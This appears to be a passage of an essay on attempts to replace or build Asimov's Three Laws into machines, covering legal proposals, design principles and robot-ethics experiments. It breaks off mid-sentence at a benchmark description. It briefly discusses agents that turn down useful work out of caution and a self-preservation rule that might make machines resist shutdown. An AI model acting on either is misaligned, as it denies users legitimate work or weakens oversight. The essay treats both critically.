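### Flocking birds and the ethical governor

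The authors used flocking birds to show how orderly behaviour can arise without anyone writing a law for it. In 1987 the computer scientist Craig Reynolds produced realistic flocks on a screen by giving each simulated bird three rules:

1. **Separation:** steer away from neighbours that are too close.
2. **Alignment:** match the average speed and direction of nearby birds.
3. **Cohesion:** steer towards the average position of nearby birds.

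None of the rules mentions the flock, and no bird leads it. The hope is that safe conduct could similarly emerge from a robot's simple built-in responses.

But these are fixed rules too, and a programmer has to choose how strongly each one acts. A simplified case with two birds at a distance r shows how much depends on that choice. Let cohesion pull them together with strength c × r and let separation push them apart with strength k ÷ r. The two are equal when

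c × r = k ÷ r, so r = √(k ÷ c).

With k = 4 and c = 1, the birds settle 2 metres apart. At 1 metre the push is 4 and the pull is 1, so they move apart. At 4 metres the pull is 4 and the push is 1, so they move closer.

A similar balance keeps Speedy circling the selenium pool in "Runaround". The programmer wants this balance in a flock, but it is a disaster for Speedy. The flocking rules are easier to program than Asimov's because they refer to distances and speeds, which a machine can measure. However, they are just as fixed, and they do not guarantee a safe result.

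A flock also has an advantage over a care robot because all its members follow the same rules. When two birds come too close, both turn away, but a child running towards a robot does not, and may even chase it. The robot has to prevent the collision alone, perhaps with a wall behind it.

Weng, Chen and Sun's system also includes the ethical governor designed by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Arkin designed it for armed military robots and named it after the governor that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. When another part of the robot's program proposes an attack, the governor checks the proposal against constraints that programmers have derived from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It lets the weapon use lethal force only if the attack violates no prohibition and a rule of engagement requires it.

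The governor answers the regulation objection better than flocking does. However inventive the rest of the program becomes, the robot cannot fire without passing the governor's check. But the check is only as good as the information it receives. "Do not attack civilians" is easy to write as a constraint, but applying it means deciding whether a man with a shovel is a civilian, which requires the kind of judgement that Weng, Chen and Sun wanted to avoid.

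Using the governor in a hospital creates a further difficulty. An armed robot has a fairly safe default, which is not to shoot. A robot halfway through lifting a patient has no such default, because it might cause harm by carrying on, stopping or letting go. Its governor would have to find the least dangerous option, not just block the proposed movement.

### A language without a vocabulary

Weng, Chen and Sun did not provide a vocabulary, a grammar or a runnable robot program for the Legal Machine Language, so nobody could test whether it makes robots safer than the Three Laws would. They assigned this work to engineers, who would build the reflexes, and legal scholars, who would supply the reflexes' content.

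A single entry might read, "If the force on the forearm exceeds 100 newtons, stop the motor." A machine can follow this rule, but someone had to choose the number. A force that only bruises a healthy adult could break a frail patient's bones. A very low limit would protect the patient but might also stop the robot from lifting anyone. The people who set the limit have to interpret the vague word "harm" so that the robot's program doesn't have to.

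The legal scholar Burkhard Schafer makes a similar point about legal software in general in *Formalising law, or, the return of the Golem*. He argues that turning law into code rests on value commitments that cannot simply be left to software developers. Weng, Chen and Sun partly anticipated this by giving lawyers a role. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, raises a stronger objection. Its *Legal Protection and its Dependencies on Text-driven Normativity* describes law as "an argumentative practice", not the application of logic or statistics. On that view, a robot may have a coded force limit, but an injured patient must be able to argue in court that the limit was wrong. The limit is acceptable as long as the code does not conclusively determine whether the maker is liable.

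Once it includes specific numerical limits, the Legal Machine Language begins to look like an ordinary safety standard. ISO's 2016 technical specification contains limits for contact between people and collaborative robots, and engineers can program them into a controller. ISO did this without a new language or a new legal status for robots. Weng, Chen and Sun were right that safety needs measurable limits inside the machine, but standards committees were mainly the ones who worked them out.

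### The chapter of 2019 and later attempts

Weng, Chen and Sun (2019) returned to the subject in *Safety Intelligence and Legal Machine Language*, a chapter in a book in honour of Yoshino, but changed very little. The chapter has the same title as their 2008 chapter and almost the same abstract, so it is probably a lightly edited reissue of that text and not a revision of the 2009 paper. The proposal still consists of a reflex system for engineers to design and safety content for legal scholars to define.

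The small changes make the claims slightly more cautious. In 2008 the authors doubted that the Three Laws would be a "suitable foundation" for robot safety, and in 2019 they were sceptical that a model based on them is "sufficient". The 2019 text also describes robots as having "limited" self-awareness instead of "a certain degree" of it. Neither phrase fits well with the third existence, whose members are not supposed to be self-aware at all. But the authors put "self-awareness" in quotation marks, so they may mean something more modest, such as a robot's ability to sense the position and condition of its own body.

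The 2019 abstract still gives the "current lack of clarity regarding robot safety guidelines" as the reason for the proposal, although ISO's standard for personal care robots was already five years old. By then, Weng's own work had also moved towards institutions. In *Robot Law 1.0*, Weng (2018) discusses "Social System Design", a strategy for better governing AI that has a body.

Other researchers have pursued the idea of law for machines in a narrower field, road traffic. Several papers in workshop proceedings edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022) discuss translating traffic rules into a form that automated vehicles can use. Traffic law suits this better than the First Law because much of it concerns speeds, distances and signals. Even so, Qiu, Lu and Schafer (2024), in *Formalisation Memories*, describe making autonomous systems comply with the law as a challenge.

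The duty to keep a safe distance from the car in front is hard to turn into a rule that a machine can follow. A programmer might write it as a gap of two seconds, which is about 28 metres at 50 km/h. The car can measure this gap, and it is usually enough on a dry road. On ice it is much too short, so the programmer has to add a rule for ice, and then decide how slippery a wet road must be before that rule applies.

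## Principles addressed to the people who build robots

Weng, Chen and Sun wanted to replace the rules inside the robot with better ones. Other critics of the Three Laws thought that the duties should fall on the people who design, own and operate robots rather than on the robots themselves. Clarke's 1993–94 article, written for computer professionals, is an early step towards this view.

### Clarke's test of the laws

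Clarke follows the laws through Asimov's fiction to see whether they would control real machines. Some of the laws' worst failures happen because a robot lacks information. In the novel *The Naked Sun*, someone tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve it. The drinker dies, although neither robot knew it was taking part in a poisoning. A character complains that roboticists have left words out of the First Law, which forbids only the harm a robot knows about. The person who gave the two orders knew the milk would be poisoned, and an ordinary law against murder covers that person without any change to the robots.

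In "Little Lost Robot", robots keep rescuing workers from brief, fairly harmless exposure to radiation, so officials obtain robots whose First Law lacks the clause on inaction. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards someone, knowing it can catch the weight in time, and then decide not to catch it. South Korea's draft charter and the Shanghai guidelines lack the same clause. The omission matters less in rules for people, because a court would be unlikely to treat dropping the weight and failing to catch it as two separate acts.

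Clarke also finds that Asimov's robots follow rules that the laws never state. He writes out five of them:

- A robot may not act at all unless the laws govern its actions.
- It must obey any robot that supervises it, though human orders come first.
- It must protect its supervising robot ahead of itself.
- It must do the work for which people programmed it, unless a higher law forbids this.
- It may not help to design or make a robot that is free of the laws.

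With the Zeroth Law, this makes nine rules, and Clarke thought even these would not always produce the right behaviour. He expected that a real set would have to come out of a political process and would probably end up as "fuzzy generalities" that nobody could program. South Korea's 2007 draft, with its call to decide "in a good way", fits that prediction.

Clarke concludes that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. Asimov's stories can't prove this, since he needed the laws to go wrong for his plots. A factory interlock is also a rule, and it works reliably because it depends on one condition that a switch can detect. Clarke's conclusion is much more convincing for broad rules that require judgement.

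Clarke also uses the laws as guidelines for the people who design, test and maintain a system. The laws protect everyone equally, while a real computer system usually serves whoever pays for it, so he wants designers to consider the other people it affects. He advises them to leave a decision to people when no known procedure can settle it. He also wants the law to establish who is liable before anything goes wrong, because people who know they will have to pay take more care. This is fairly easy in Asimov's world, where the manufacturer owns every robot. Clarke found that most real legal systems had large gaps on the subject, and that professional codes of ethics had not caught up with the technology either.

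### Laws about robots

In 2007, when South Korea announced guidelines for "the robots themselves", Kerr wrote that Asimov's laws are guidelines "about" robots, not for them. In his reading, the laws constrain the people who build ever more intelligent machines, so that the machines remain friendly servants. He expected the Korean charter to work the same way, despite the wording of its announcement.

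Kerr's reading does not quite fit the fiction, in which Speedy's own brain weighs an order against a danger. But Speedy has the laws only because a manufacturer built them in. The same rule can be both a design requirement for the manufacturer and an instruction for the machine, though in 2007 only the design requirement was possible outside fiction.

A draft report of the European Parliament (2017) interpreted Asimov's laws the same way, but for a different reason. It stated that unless robots become self-aware, the laws must apply to designers, producers and operators, because nobody can convert them into machine code. That reason depends on the state of technology. People can now give the laws to a language model as plain text, although this does not guarantee that a robot will follow them. Kerr's reason still holds, since somebody has to decide which rules the model receives.

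The report also led to a controversy over whether the law should treat some autonomous robots as "electronic persons", which would have meant addressing rules to the robots themselves. The European Parliament adopted its resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, in February 2017.

Kerr worried that charters might distract people from the social roles they give to machines. He quoted a washing-machine advertisement from the 1920s that called laundry "a task for a machine, not for your wife" and urged the husband to buy her one. The machine made the work lighter, but the advertisers still assumed it was hers. A household robot could obey all Three Laws without changing that assumption.

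### Murphy and Woods's three laws of responsible robotics

In 2009 the roboticist Robin Murphy and the engineer David Woods, who studies how people work with automation, rewrote Asimov's laws one by one. They thought his version made the robot responsible for safety, although after an accident people would look for whoever had set the robot up badly or failed to stop it.

| | Asimov | Murphy and Woods |
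|---|---|---|
| First | A robot may not harm people or let them come to harm | People may not deploy a robot unless it and those working with it meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics |
| Second | A robot must obey people | A robot must respond to people in a way that suits their roles |
| Third | A robot must protect itself | A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can pass control smoothly to others |

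Murphy and Woods's first law requires an engineer to begin with safety and add the interesting features later. The robot should carry a recorder like an aircraft's, and the team should have a written safety plan and checklists. A robot will lose its radio signal some day, at a time the engineer cannot predict, so the engineer should program it to stop or return home when that happens. Murphy and Woods suggest imagining what a group of experts would write about the robot after an accident.

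Murphy and Woods had reason to think that roboticists needed this law. In 1995 a team from Carnegie Mellon University set out to cross the United States in a self-driving car without all the necessary permits, and the authorities stopped it in Kansas. Murphy and Woods describe a culture in some laboratories of asking for forgiveness rather than permission. But their law can only hold roboticists to standards that exist, and Kabe and colleagues found in the same year that there were no worldwide safety standards specific to service robots.

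The second law replaces obedience with responsiveness. A hospital robot that passes a visitor in a corridor should acknowledge the visitor as well as avoid a collision, perhaps by saying "excuse me" or turning its camera toward them. It should ignore a hacker and ask for confirmation when someone gives an order beyond their authority. The engineer therefore has to list the people the robot will meet, decide what each may ask of it, and find a way for it to tell them apart. Asimov's Second Law makes no such distinctions, so a robot following it would give a burglar's order the same weight as its owner's.

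Murphy and Woods's third law addresses a fault in robots of the time. Bomb-disposal robots relied on a remote operator for every movement, even though engineers had known since the 1960s how to make a machine refuse a dangerous move unless the operator insisted. Murphy and Woods compare this reliance to an astronaut having to ask mission control for permission to duck. They also warn against the opposite design, in which a robot acts alone until it runs into trouble and then suddenly hands the problem to a person.

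The engineer has to allow time for an operator to take over. If the operator needs 6 seconds to find the right screen and understand the situation, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 9 metres in that time. It must ask for help at least 9 metres before an obstacle, or slow down. Sometimes the machine should keep control. For example, when a pilot would have too little time to react, software may override commands that would take the aircraft beyond its safe limits.

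Only the first of the three laws has a human as its subject. The other two still begin with "A robot must", though Murphy and Woods address them to developers. They expect these two laws to require more capable robots than engineers could then build. Murphy and Woods are therefore demanding that people take responsibility for what they put into the machine, more than they are transferring duties from machines to people.

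### The British principles of 2010

In September 2010 the British research councils for engineering and physical sciences (EPSRC) and for arts and humanities (AHRC) brought about 25 people to the New Forest to discuss robots and society. In *Can robots be Three Laws safe?*, the roboticist Alan Winfield (2010) reported from the meeting that he had always considered Asimov's laws worthless, but had revised that opinion because the group had managed to draft five laws of its own for designers and operators. He added in a comment that making robots behave ethically would take years of research, and that guidelines for the people who make and sell them were more urgent, especially for robots that work with children or vulnerable people.

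The EPSRC put the principles online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) published them in print as *Principles of robotics*. Boden and colleagues object that Asimov's laws treat robots "as if they were people", and argue that any law must instead apply to the humans who design and use robots.

| Principle | What it asks of people |
|---|---|
| 1. Robots are tools with many uses | Do not design them solely or mainly to kill or harm, "except in the interests of national security" |
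| 2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents | Design and operate robots to comply with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy, as far as is practicable |
| 3. Robots are products | Use design processes that assure safety and security |
| 4. Robots are manufactured artefacts | Do not deceive vulnerable users in order to exploit them; make it clear that the robot is a machine |
| 5. Someone is legally responsible for each robot | Make it possible to find out who |

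In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2016) explains that the group meant the first three principles to correct Asimov's laws. A robot cannot murder anyone because it is not a responsible party, so the first principle forbids people to make it a tool for killing. Most of the group would have liked a ban without exceptions, but armies already used armed robots, and the group feared that nobody would take the list seriously if it opened with a rule that governments were openly breaking. South Korea's drafters also left out military robots.

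The second principle replaces obedience to orders with compliance with the law, and the third replaces the robot's self-protection with the protection of people from badly made robots. The group went further than existing law by deleting a phrase that would have let owners equip a robot to defend itself, for instance by giving a thief electric shocks.

The fourth principle required the most debate. Boden and colleagues describe a toy companion whose manufacturer waits until the owner is attached to it, then claims that the toy has needs that cost money. A robot may give an impression of intelligence, but its user should always be able to find out what it really is. Some roboticists told Bryson that a robot needs to deceive lonely people in order to comfort them. She replied that experiments could settle this, but that deception seemed unlikely to be necessary, since people become attached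 to characters in novels without believing they are real.

For the fifth principle, the group thought that robots should be treated like cars rather than pets. Britain keeps a register of who is responsible for each car but has none for cats and dogs. The group suggested either a register or a searchable online licence that names both the maker and the person who acquired the robot. China's 2026 identity number leads to the maker but does not by itself identify the owner.

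Bryson also recounts that the research council feared the public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and wanted to shift attention towards the safety of robots. Officials in Japan and South Korea had similar motives. But the academics added that robots are never to blame and that makers should not mislead users about what robots can do. The council had not sought these two points and knew they would annoy some of the researchers it funded.

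The principles have no legal force of their own. Britain's standards body incorporated them into BS 8611, its 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots, which lists deception as a hazard. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted five AI principles. Bryson considers them essentially the same as the robotics principles, except that one on human well-being replaces the one on weapons.

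### Legal duties, ethical duties and the review of 2016

In *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2017) agreed with the direction of the British principles but objected that they mix legal and ethical duties. Readers may take "should" to mean that compliance is optional, even where the law already punishes a breach. The principles also add little to existing law, although a code of ethics could require more.

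His best example is the second principle, which says robots should comply with the law "as far as is practicable". Companies must obey the law whether or not they find it practicable. On the third principle, he points out that a robot that a university builds for its own research may not legally be a "product", in which case product law would not apply to it. He recommends stating first what a particular country's law requires, then whether that law should change, and finally which ethical demands go beyond it.

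Müller is less convincing on the fifth principle. He thinks it only restates the law, since people and companies are already liable for their actions. But if a stray robot knocks down a fence, the fence's owner may have a good claim and still not know whom to sue. The British group wanted to solve that problem, and a register of robots would have been new.

Britain's main AI research society held a workshop in Sheffield on 4 April 2016 to review the principles. According to Prescott and Szollosy's *Ethical principles of robotics* (2017), the organisers asked for comments on whether the principles were correct about what robots are, whether they covered all the important issues, and whether developers, users and lawmakers could apply them. They received fourteen commentaries. The participants also voted on fourteen amendments and other proposals. Prescott and Szollosy report that nine passed,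 but their breakdown of the votes shows a majority for only seven. Everyone agreed that the principles needed amending through a thorough and inclusive process.

Participants argued most about whether robots are only tools. Szollosy (2017), in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, claims that the principles failed to last because the 2010 group did not start with an adequate understanding of what it means to be human. Bryson's defence is that, whatever robots could become, nobody should build one that is a person, because someone always owns a robot and owning a person is wrong. Anderson had objected that the Three Laws would enslave a robot with moral standing, and Bryson would avoid that wrong by never making such a robot.

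The philosopher Paula Boddington (2016) made a more practical criticism in *EPSRC principles of robotics*. She thought that replacing human action with robotic action might change whom people hold responsible, and that design and use might need separate principles. A hospital knows whom to question first when a nurse drops a patient, but when a robot does, the cause may lie with its designer, the manager who put it on a crowded ward, or both. The British principles allow the designer and manager to share liability, but give little guidance on what each should have done beforehand.

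### What duties on people leave undone

*Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (Barthelmess and Furbach, 2014) argues that we do not. Its example is a car that brakes when it detects an obstacle. The car protects people because engineers designed it to, and nobody has ever asked for the Three Laws to be programmed into it. Barthelmess and Furbach instead want a ban on building and using robots that violate the First Law, modelled on the treaty against chemical weapons. They have armed drones in mind. But the First Law also forbids allowing harm through inaction, so a literal ban would include a robot vacuum cleaner that does not help its owner in a medical emergency.

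The braking car also supports the other side. It follows a rule to brake when an obstacle is too close, and it needs that rule because the driver may react too slowly. Remote operation adds to the delay. A Japanese delivery robot at its top speed of 6 km/h covers 1.67 metres per second. If the video takes 0.3 seconds to reach the operator and the operator takes another second to react, the robot travels about 2.2 metres before it begins to brake. The safety of a child who steps out 1 metre ahead therefore depends on what the robot does by itself. The law can hold the operator or the maker responsible for a collision, but neither can intervene in time to prevent it.

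Liability for an accident helps prevent the next one only if the people who might have to pay can foresee the danger and afford to reduce it. A start-up with no assets also has less to lose than an established manufacturer. For these reasons, Robohub's *Law-abiding robots* suggests that insurance may be a better incentive for safety work than compensation alone, since an insurer can charge more for a dangerous design before anyone gets hurt.

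Machines that share software are also hard to insure. Suppose 10,000 robots each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone in a given year. The insurer can expect one claim a year on average. If the accidents are independent, fewer than one year in a thousand will bring more than five claims. But if the only danger is a software fault that affects every robot at once, the average is the same, but nearly all years bring no claims and a rare year brings 10,000. Few insurers could survive such a year, and they could not predict it from a long record without accidents.

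Robots therefore still need rules when the duties fall on people, and those duties determine who must write the rules, test them and pay when they fail. Brookings' *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* calls the ethics of the people behind the machines the bigger issue and raises the question of which code a young roboticist could turn to. The British principles are one such code, but a roboticist who follows them still has to decide when the robot should brake.

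### Existing law as the rule set

In *A Case for AI Safety via Law*, Jeffrey Johnston (2023) proposes taking the rules for AI systems from the law. He agrees that a small, fixed set like Asimov's cannot work, and would instead give AI systems access to the current text of every law that applies to what they are doing. Legislators and courts would keep that text up to date. In 2009 he had already suggested connecting every advanced AI to a single large database of statutes and court decisions.

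Johnston would add three rules from the computer scientist Oren Etzioni. An AI system must be subject to all the laws that apply to its human operator, must disclose that it is not human, and must not keep or pass on confidential information without permission from its source. With these in place, Johnston considers Asimov's laws mostly unnecessary. The First Law might suit a robot bodyguard if it allowed a small harm to prevent a larger one. The Second Law should require robots to refuse illegal orders. He rejects the Third Law because a self-preservation rule might encourage designers to build machines that try to survive at all costs.

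Johnston changes the addressee of Etzioni's first rule by making AI systems subject to the laws that apply to humans, not only those that apply to the operator. Boden and colleagues hold that a robot is never legally responsible for anything, so they assign all the duties to the people who design, manufacture, own and use it. Johnston wants effective intervention against an AI system that breaks the law, but a victim could collect nothing from a machine without money and would still need a person or a company to sue. The same problem arises with South Korea's proposed electronic persons.

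As evidence, Johnston points out that legal systems have stabilised human societies throughout history, and that countries with a stronger rule of law tend to be richer and more peaceful. But people can fear punishment and care about their reputation, so this evidence does not show that a machine will comply just because someone has given it the text of a law. Johnston leaves it to others to work out how to build law-abiding AI.

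Statutes also offer little guidance on how firmly a robot may hold a patient's arm. Johnston can fairly reply that he defines law very broadly, to include technical standards, contracts and even household rules, so an ISO force limit would count. But then the useful rule comes from an engineering committee, and the robot must work out which of thousands of rules applies and what to do when two conflict.

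People can also break a law for a good reason and defend themselves afterwards. A driver with a dying passenger may exceed the speed limit on an empty road and explain why to a judge. A car that obeyed the whole traffic code would keep to the limit unless lawmakers had written an exception for emergencies, and even then it would have to detect whether the passenger was ill enough for the exception to apply.

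## Experiments that gave robots Asimov-style rules

A few research groups have built parts of the Three Laws into machines and recorded the results. Each had to decide how to represent "harm" in the machine. A 1994 planning program used a logical condition that it must not make false. In 2014, a simulator calculated harm as a number for a small wheeled robot. By 2025, researchers could leave the word in plain English because they were working with language models.

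### Conditions that a planner must not disturb

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions to achieve a goal. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, describe two agents that cause damage while following an order. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A software agent ordered to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

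To address this problem, Weld and Etzioni let the owner write down two kinds of conditions. They decided against scoring every possible state of the world and having the agent look for the plan with the best score, because the agent might have to examine every plan. Let W₀ be the world at the start, W₁ to Wₙ the world after each of the plan's n actions, and C a condition.

- **dont-disturb(C):** if C is true in W₀, it must be true in every later state, from W₁ to Wₙ.
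- **restore(C):** if C is true in W₀, it must be true again in Wₙ, unless the goal itself requires C to be false.

They protect the files with this constraint:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or", and f stands for any file, so every file must either be on a backup tape or still exist. The agent may delete a file that is on tape, but not one that isn't, because then both conditions would be false.

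Suppose that a 100 MB disk holds 94 MB and the only file large enough to make a difference is paper.tex, which is not on tape. When the planner considers deleting it, a test reports a conflict with the constraint. The planner then has four possible repairs:

1. **Disavow:** ignore the conflict if the damage already existed at the start. Here the file still exists, so this fails.
2. **Confront:** if the action does damage only under certain circumstances, make sure they don't arise. This fails too, because deleting a file always removes it.
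3. **Evade:** make another part of the constraint true, in this case by copying the file to tape first.
4. **Refuse:** drop the action and look for another way to free up space.

If no safe plan exists, the agent does not carry out the order. A dont-disturb constraint therefore outranks an order, as the First Law outranks the Second. A restore constraint ranks below the order, because it only requires the agent to tidy up afterwards, for example by recompressing old mail files that it decompressed to search.

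The test takes little computation. It compares each effect of an action with each part of the constraint, so the time grows with the number of effects times the number of parts. An action with 5 effects and a constraint with 20 parts need about 100 comparisons. The test's impact on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer plans to examine, but the planner may have to search much deeper for a safe one, and it may never stop.

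An agent that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, since it changes nothing. Doing nothing is therefore a safe default for the planner, but Asimov's "through inaction" clause forbids it. Weld and Etzioni considered adding the clause by extending the constraints to damage that other people cause. They foresaw that the agent would not know what those people were trying to do, so it might tidy up while they were still working. They also expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying. If it could not observe everything, it might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

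The method also assumes that the agent has complete and correct information, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has a predictable result. These assumptions may hold for a while on one person's computer, but they never hold in a nursing home. Designers also have to think of each condition in advance. The planner protects files because they included a constraint for files, but if no constraint mentioned the owner's inbox, nothing would stop it from filling the inbox with junk.

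### A robot that simulates its next moves

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a robot that acts on part of the inaction clause. The robot simulates itself and its surroundings every half second and uses the results to choose its next move. The simulator runs about 600 times faster than real time, which lets the robot simulate 300 seconds of events in each half second. That is enough to compare about 30 moves, looking 10 seconds ahead for each.

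The researchers explain the scoring with an example in which a robot and a person are both near a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person, who does not fall in |
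| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If every move is equally safe for the person, the robot picks one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the move with the lowest danger score for the person. Here it moves ahead and right, although two other moves would carry no risk for the robot.

Winfield and colleagues note how closely this rule matches the First Law. The rule also settles a conflict that Asimov's wording leaves open. The First Law forbids the robot to injure the person or let the person fall, but in this example the robot can avoid only one of the two. The rule allows the collision because it scores 4 and the fall scores 10. An engineer chose those scores, however, and a low-speed collision might need a score above 4 if the person were frail.

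The researchers used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. One robot had the simulator. Another stood in for the person and drove straight towards the hole, which it could not detect. The first robot could save it by getting in its way, because the second robot's sensors made it swerve around obstacles. The first robot chose among a grid of destinations, and its program scored each one by combining a pull towards the robot's own goal with a stronger pull towards anyone in danger.

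When one robot was in danger, the rescuer saved it in every run, but the task was much easier than a real rescue. The hole existed only in software, a camera system supplied the robots' positions, and the rescuer was given the hole's location, so it never had to recognise a person or a hole.

### Two in danger

The researchers then added a second robot in danger, at the same distance from the hole as the first. Winfield (2014) gives the exact counts for the 33 runs in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*.

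| Robots saved | Runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14 | 42% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Both | 3 | 9% |

Winfield said the rescuer had enough time to save one of the two robots, and he found the reason for the 14 failures in the videos. The rescuer set off towards one robot, turned towards the other almost immediately, and lost so much time that it reached neither. Winfield called this dithering. When a reader commented on the post, he conceded that he had gone a little too far in writing that the robot changed its mind.

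The program kept no record of its earlier choices. It started afresh every half second with the latest positions, which helped it correct errors in its predictions but also meant it could abandon a rescue it had begun. In the successful runs, small differences in the robots' timing and starting positions led the simulator to detect one danger before the other.

The failure resembles Speedy's circling in "Runaround", where the robot was caught between an order and its own safety. The Three Laws rank those two, but they protect the two people in Winfield's experiment equally under the First Law, so a stricter ranking of the laws would not have prevented the failure.

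Winfield and colleagues chose not to add a rule for deciding which of the two robots to save, because they thought such a rule should be based on ethics rather than engineering. That is a good reason not to let a programmer decide that children come before adults, but a weaker reason to leave out a random choice, which does not rank anyone. Another reader of the blog quoted Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which modern robots choose at random in such cases and then stick to their choice. Clarke had suggested something similar for Speedy. A random choice would probably have saved one robot in most of the 14 failed runs.

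### Checking every possible run

A robot's next run cannot be predicted with certainty from 33 earlier ones, so Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, used model checking, in which a program explores every possible run of another program and tests whether a stated property always holds. This works only if the number of situations is finite, so they replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid. The hole was in the middle, and at each step each of two simulated people had a 50% chance of moving towards it.

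They proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that nobody ever fell into the hole, because the robot moved in straight lines and the hole was sometimes in its way. They did prove that no person fell in if the robot detected that the person was in danger and had a safe path to them.

This result looks better than the 2014 one because the simplified grid world had removed the dilemma. Whenever both people were in danger at once, the hole happened to block the robot's path to the second person, so the robot never had to choose. Dennis and colleagues traced this to the robot's first move, which always took it to the same far corner. The proof is correct for the grid, but it gives little reason to expect the same behaviour in the physical arena. Three of the researchers and a fourth colleague later acknowledged that the grid gave very different probabilities from the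 physical experiments.

### A governor that follows the ranking

These three and a colleague then built a version that applies all Three Laws in order. *On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes how they added an "ethical layer" to the controller of a NAO, a small humanoid robot. Like Arkin's governor for armed robots, the layer checks the actions that the rest of the program proposes. The simulator in Winfield's earlier design had a similar role. Robohub explains that it ruled out certain actions, and that engineers could also use it to block whatever a safety standard such as ISO 13482 forbids.

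A filter cannot start a rescue that nobody has proposed. The new layer therefore includes a planner, which suggests three points where the robot could step into a person's path if the person seems to be heading for danger. The simulator predicts the result of each option, and the layer compares the options in this order:

1. Which option keeps the person further from danger?
2. If they are equal on that, which takes the robot closer to the place where a person ordered it to go?
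3. If they are still equal, which keeps the robot further from danger?
4. If that is equal too, the robot prefers to wait longer at the meeting point when the person is far from danger, and to walk less when the person is close to it.

The first three steps follow Asimov's ranking. The researchers added the fourth because waiting leaves a margin for errors and the robot might fall over if it walks.

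The robot treats two options as equal on a point if both are good enough, such as when both keep the person at least 1.5 metres from danger. Without this threshold, it would disobey any order that left the person even a millimetre closer to danger than some alternative. With it, the robot can obey orders, as the Second Law requires, when the person would be safe enough either way. The threshold also defines harm by a distance that the engineers can change, and they lowered it to 1 metre in one of the trials.

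Bremner and colleagues demonstrated the layer with two NAOs, one of which played the person.

| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Its own program sends it to a dangerous object | Went to a safe object instead |
| The "person" orders it to the dangerous object | Obeyed |
| The "person" walks towards the dangerous object | Stepped in the way, then went to its own goal |
| The "person" does the same after ordering the robot to the dangerous object | Stepped in the way first, then obeyed the order |
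| The "person" walks towards danger, and the rules in step 4 are switched on | Stepped in the way later, at a point where it had time to wait |

The robot followed the ranking each time, including in the fourth case, where it had to postpone the order and carry it out later. But each case is a single demonstration, which the researchers describe as representative of several. The robots were also very slow. The NAO that played the person walked at about 2 cm per second, half the rescuer's speed, and the layer updated its choice about once a second. Between two decisions, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second would cover almost all of the 1.5-metre safety distance.

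The layer logs the options, their scores and the rule that decided between them. METI's 2007 draft guidelines called for robots to record the injuries they caused. An investigator could also use the layer's log to see why the robot chose as it did, which a court might find more useful than the injury record.

### What the proof covered

Bremner and colleagues used model checking again, this time on the code that makes the choice. They verified, for example, that the robot never chose an option that put the person in more danger than an alternative would. With two options, the check covered 1,192 states and took less than a minute for each property. With three, they gave up after a week. They then reduced the number of combinations by adding assumptions, such as that if option A is safer than B and B is safer than C, A is safer than C. The check still covered 1,708,076 states and took about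 three days for each property.

Adding one more option multiplied the number of states by more than 1,400. The researchers considered three options sufficient because the planner adds three at a time. But in the rescue trials the robot compared five options (the three meeting points and the two objects), and a household robot might have hundreds.

The proof also assumes that the simulator's predictions are correct. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a person will stop, the robot can choose the wrong option while still following the ranking. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics*, add that the check did not establish whether the ranking matched the values of the people affected. Bremner and colleagues chose Asimov's laws only as a familiar test case and did not recommend them.

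Dennis and Fisher describe a rule that went wrong even though the code applied it correctly. They gave a simulated smart home the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids, among other things, using a bad effect as a means to a good one. When there was a fire at night, the house was supposed to turn on the lights so that people could see their way out. The researchers had given people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. The total was positive, at +9, but the negative value made having the lights on a bad effect. Since the lights were a means of getting people out, the principle ruled out the evacuation.

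The researchers had not foreseen this, and the system's builders at first disagreed about how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity as a side effect of the lights, so that the lights themselves no longer count as bad. They conclude that someone has to test the rules on specific situations, such as a fire at night, even if the people affected have already approved them.

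### Rules in plain English

Language models let engineers give a machine rules without first turning them into logic or numbers, which weakens Weng, Chen and Sun's formality objection. In a robot constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language, engineers can place the Three Laws before the model's other instructions.

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), a team at Google DeepMind, tested such lists in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. By semantic safety they mean common-sense precautions that nobody could list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. They created a set of test questions, the ASIMOV Benchmark, from three kinds of material:

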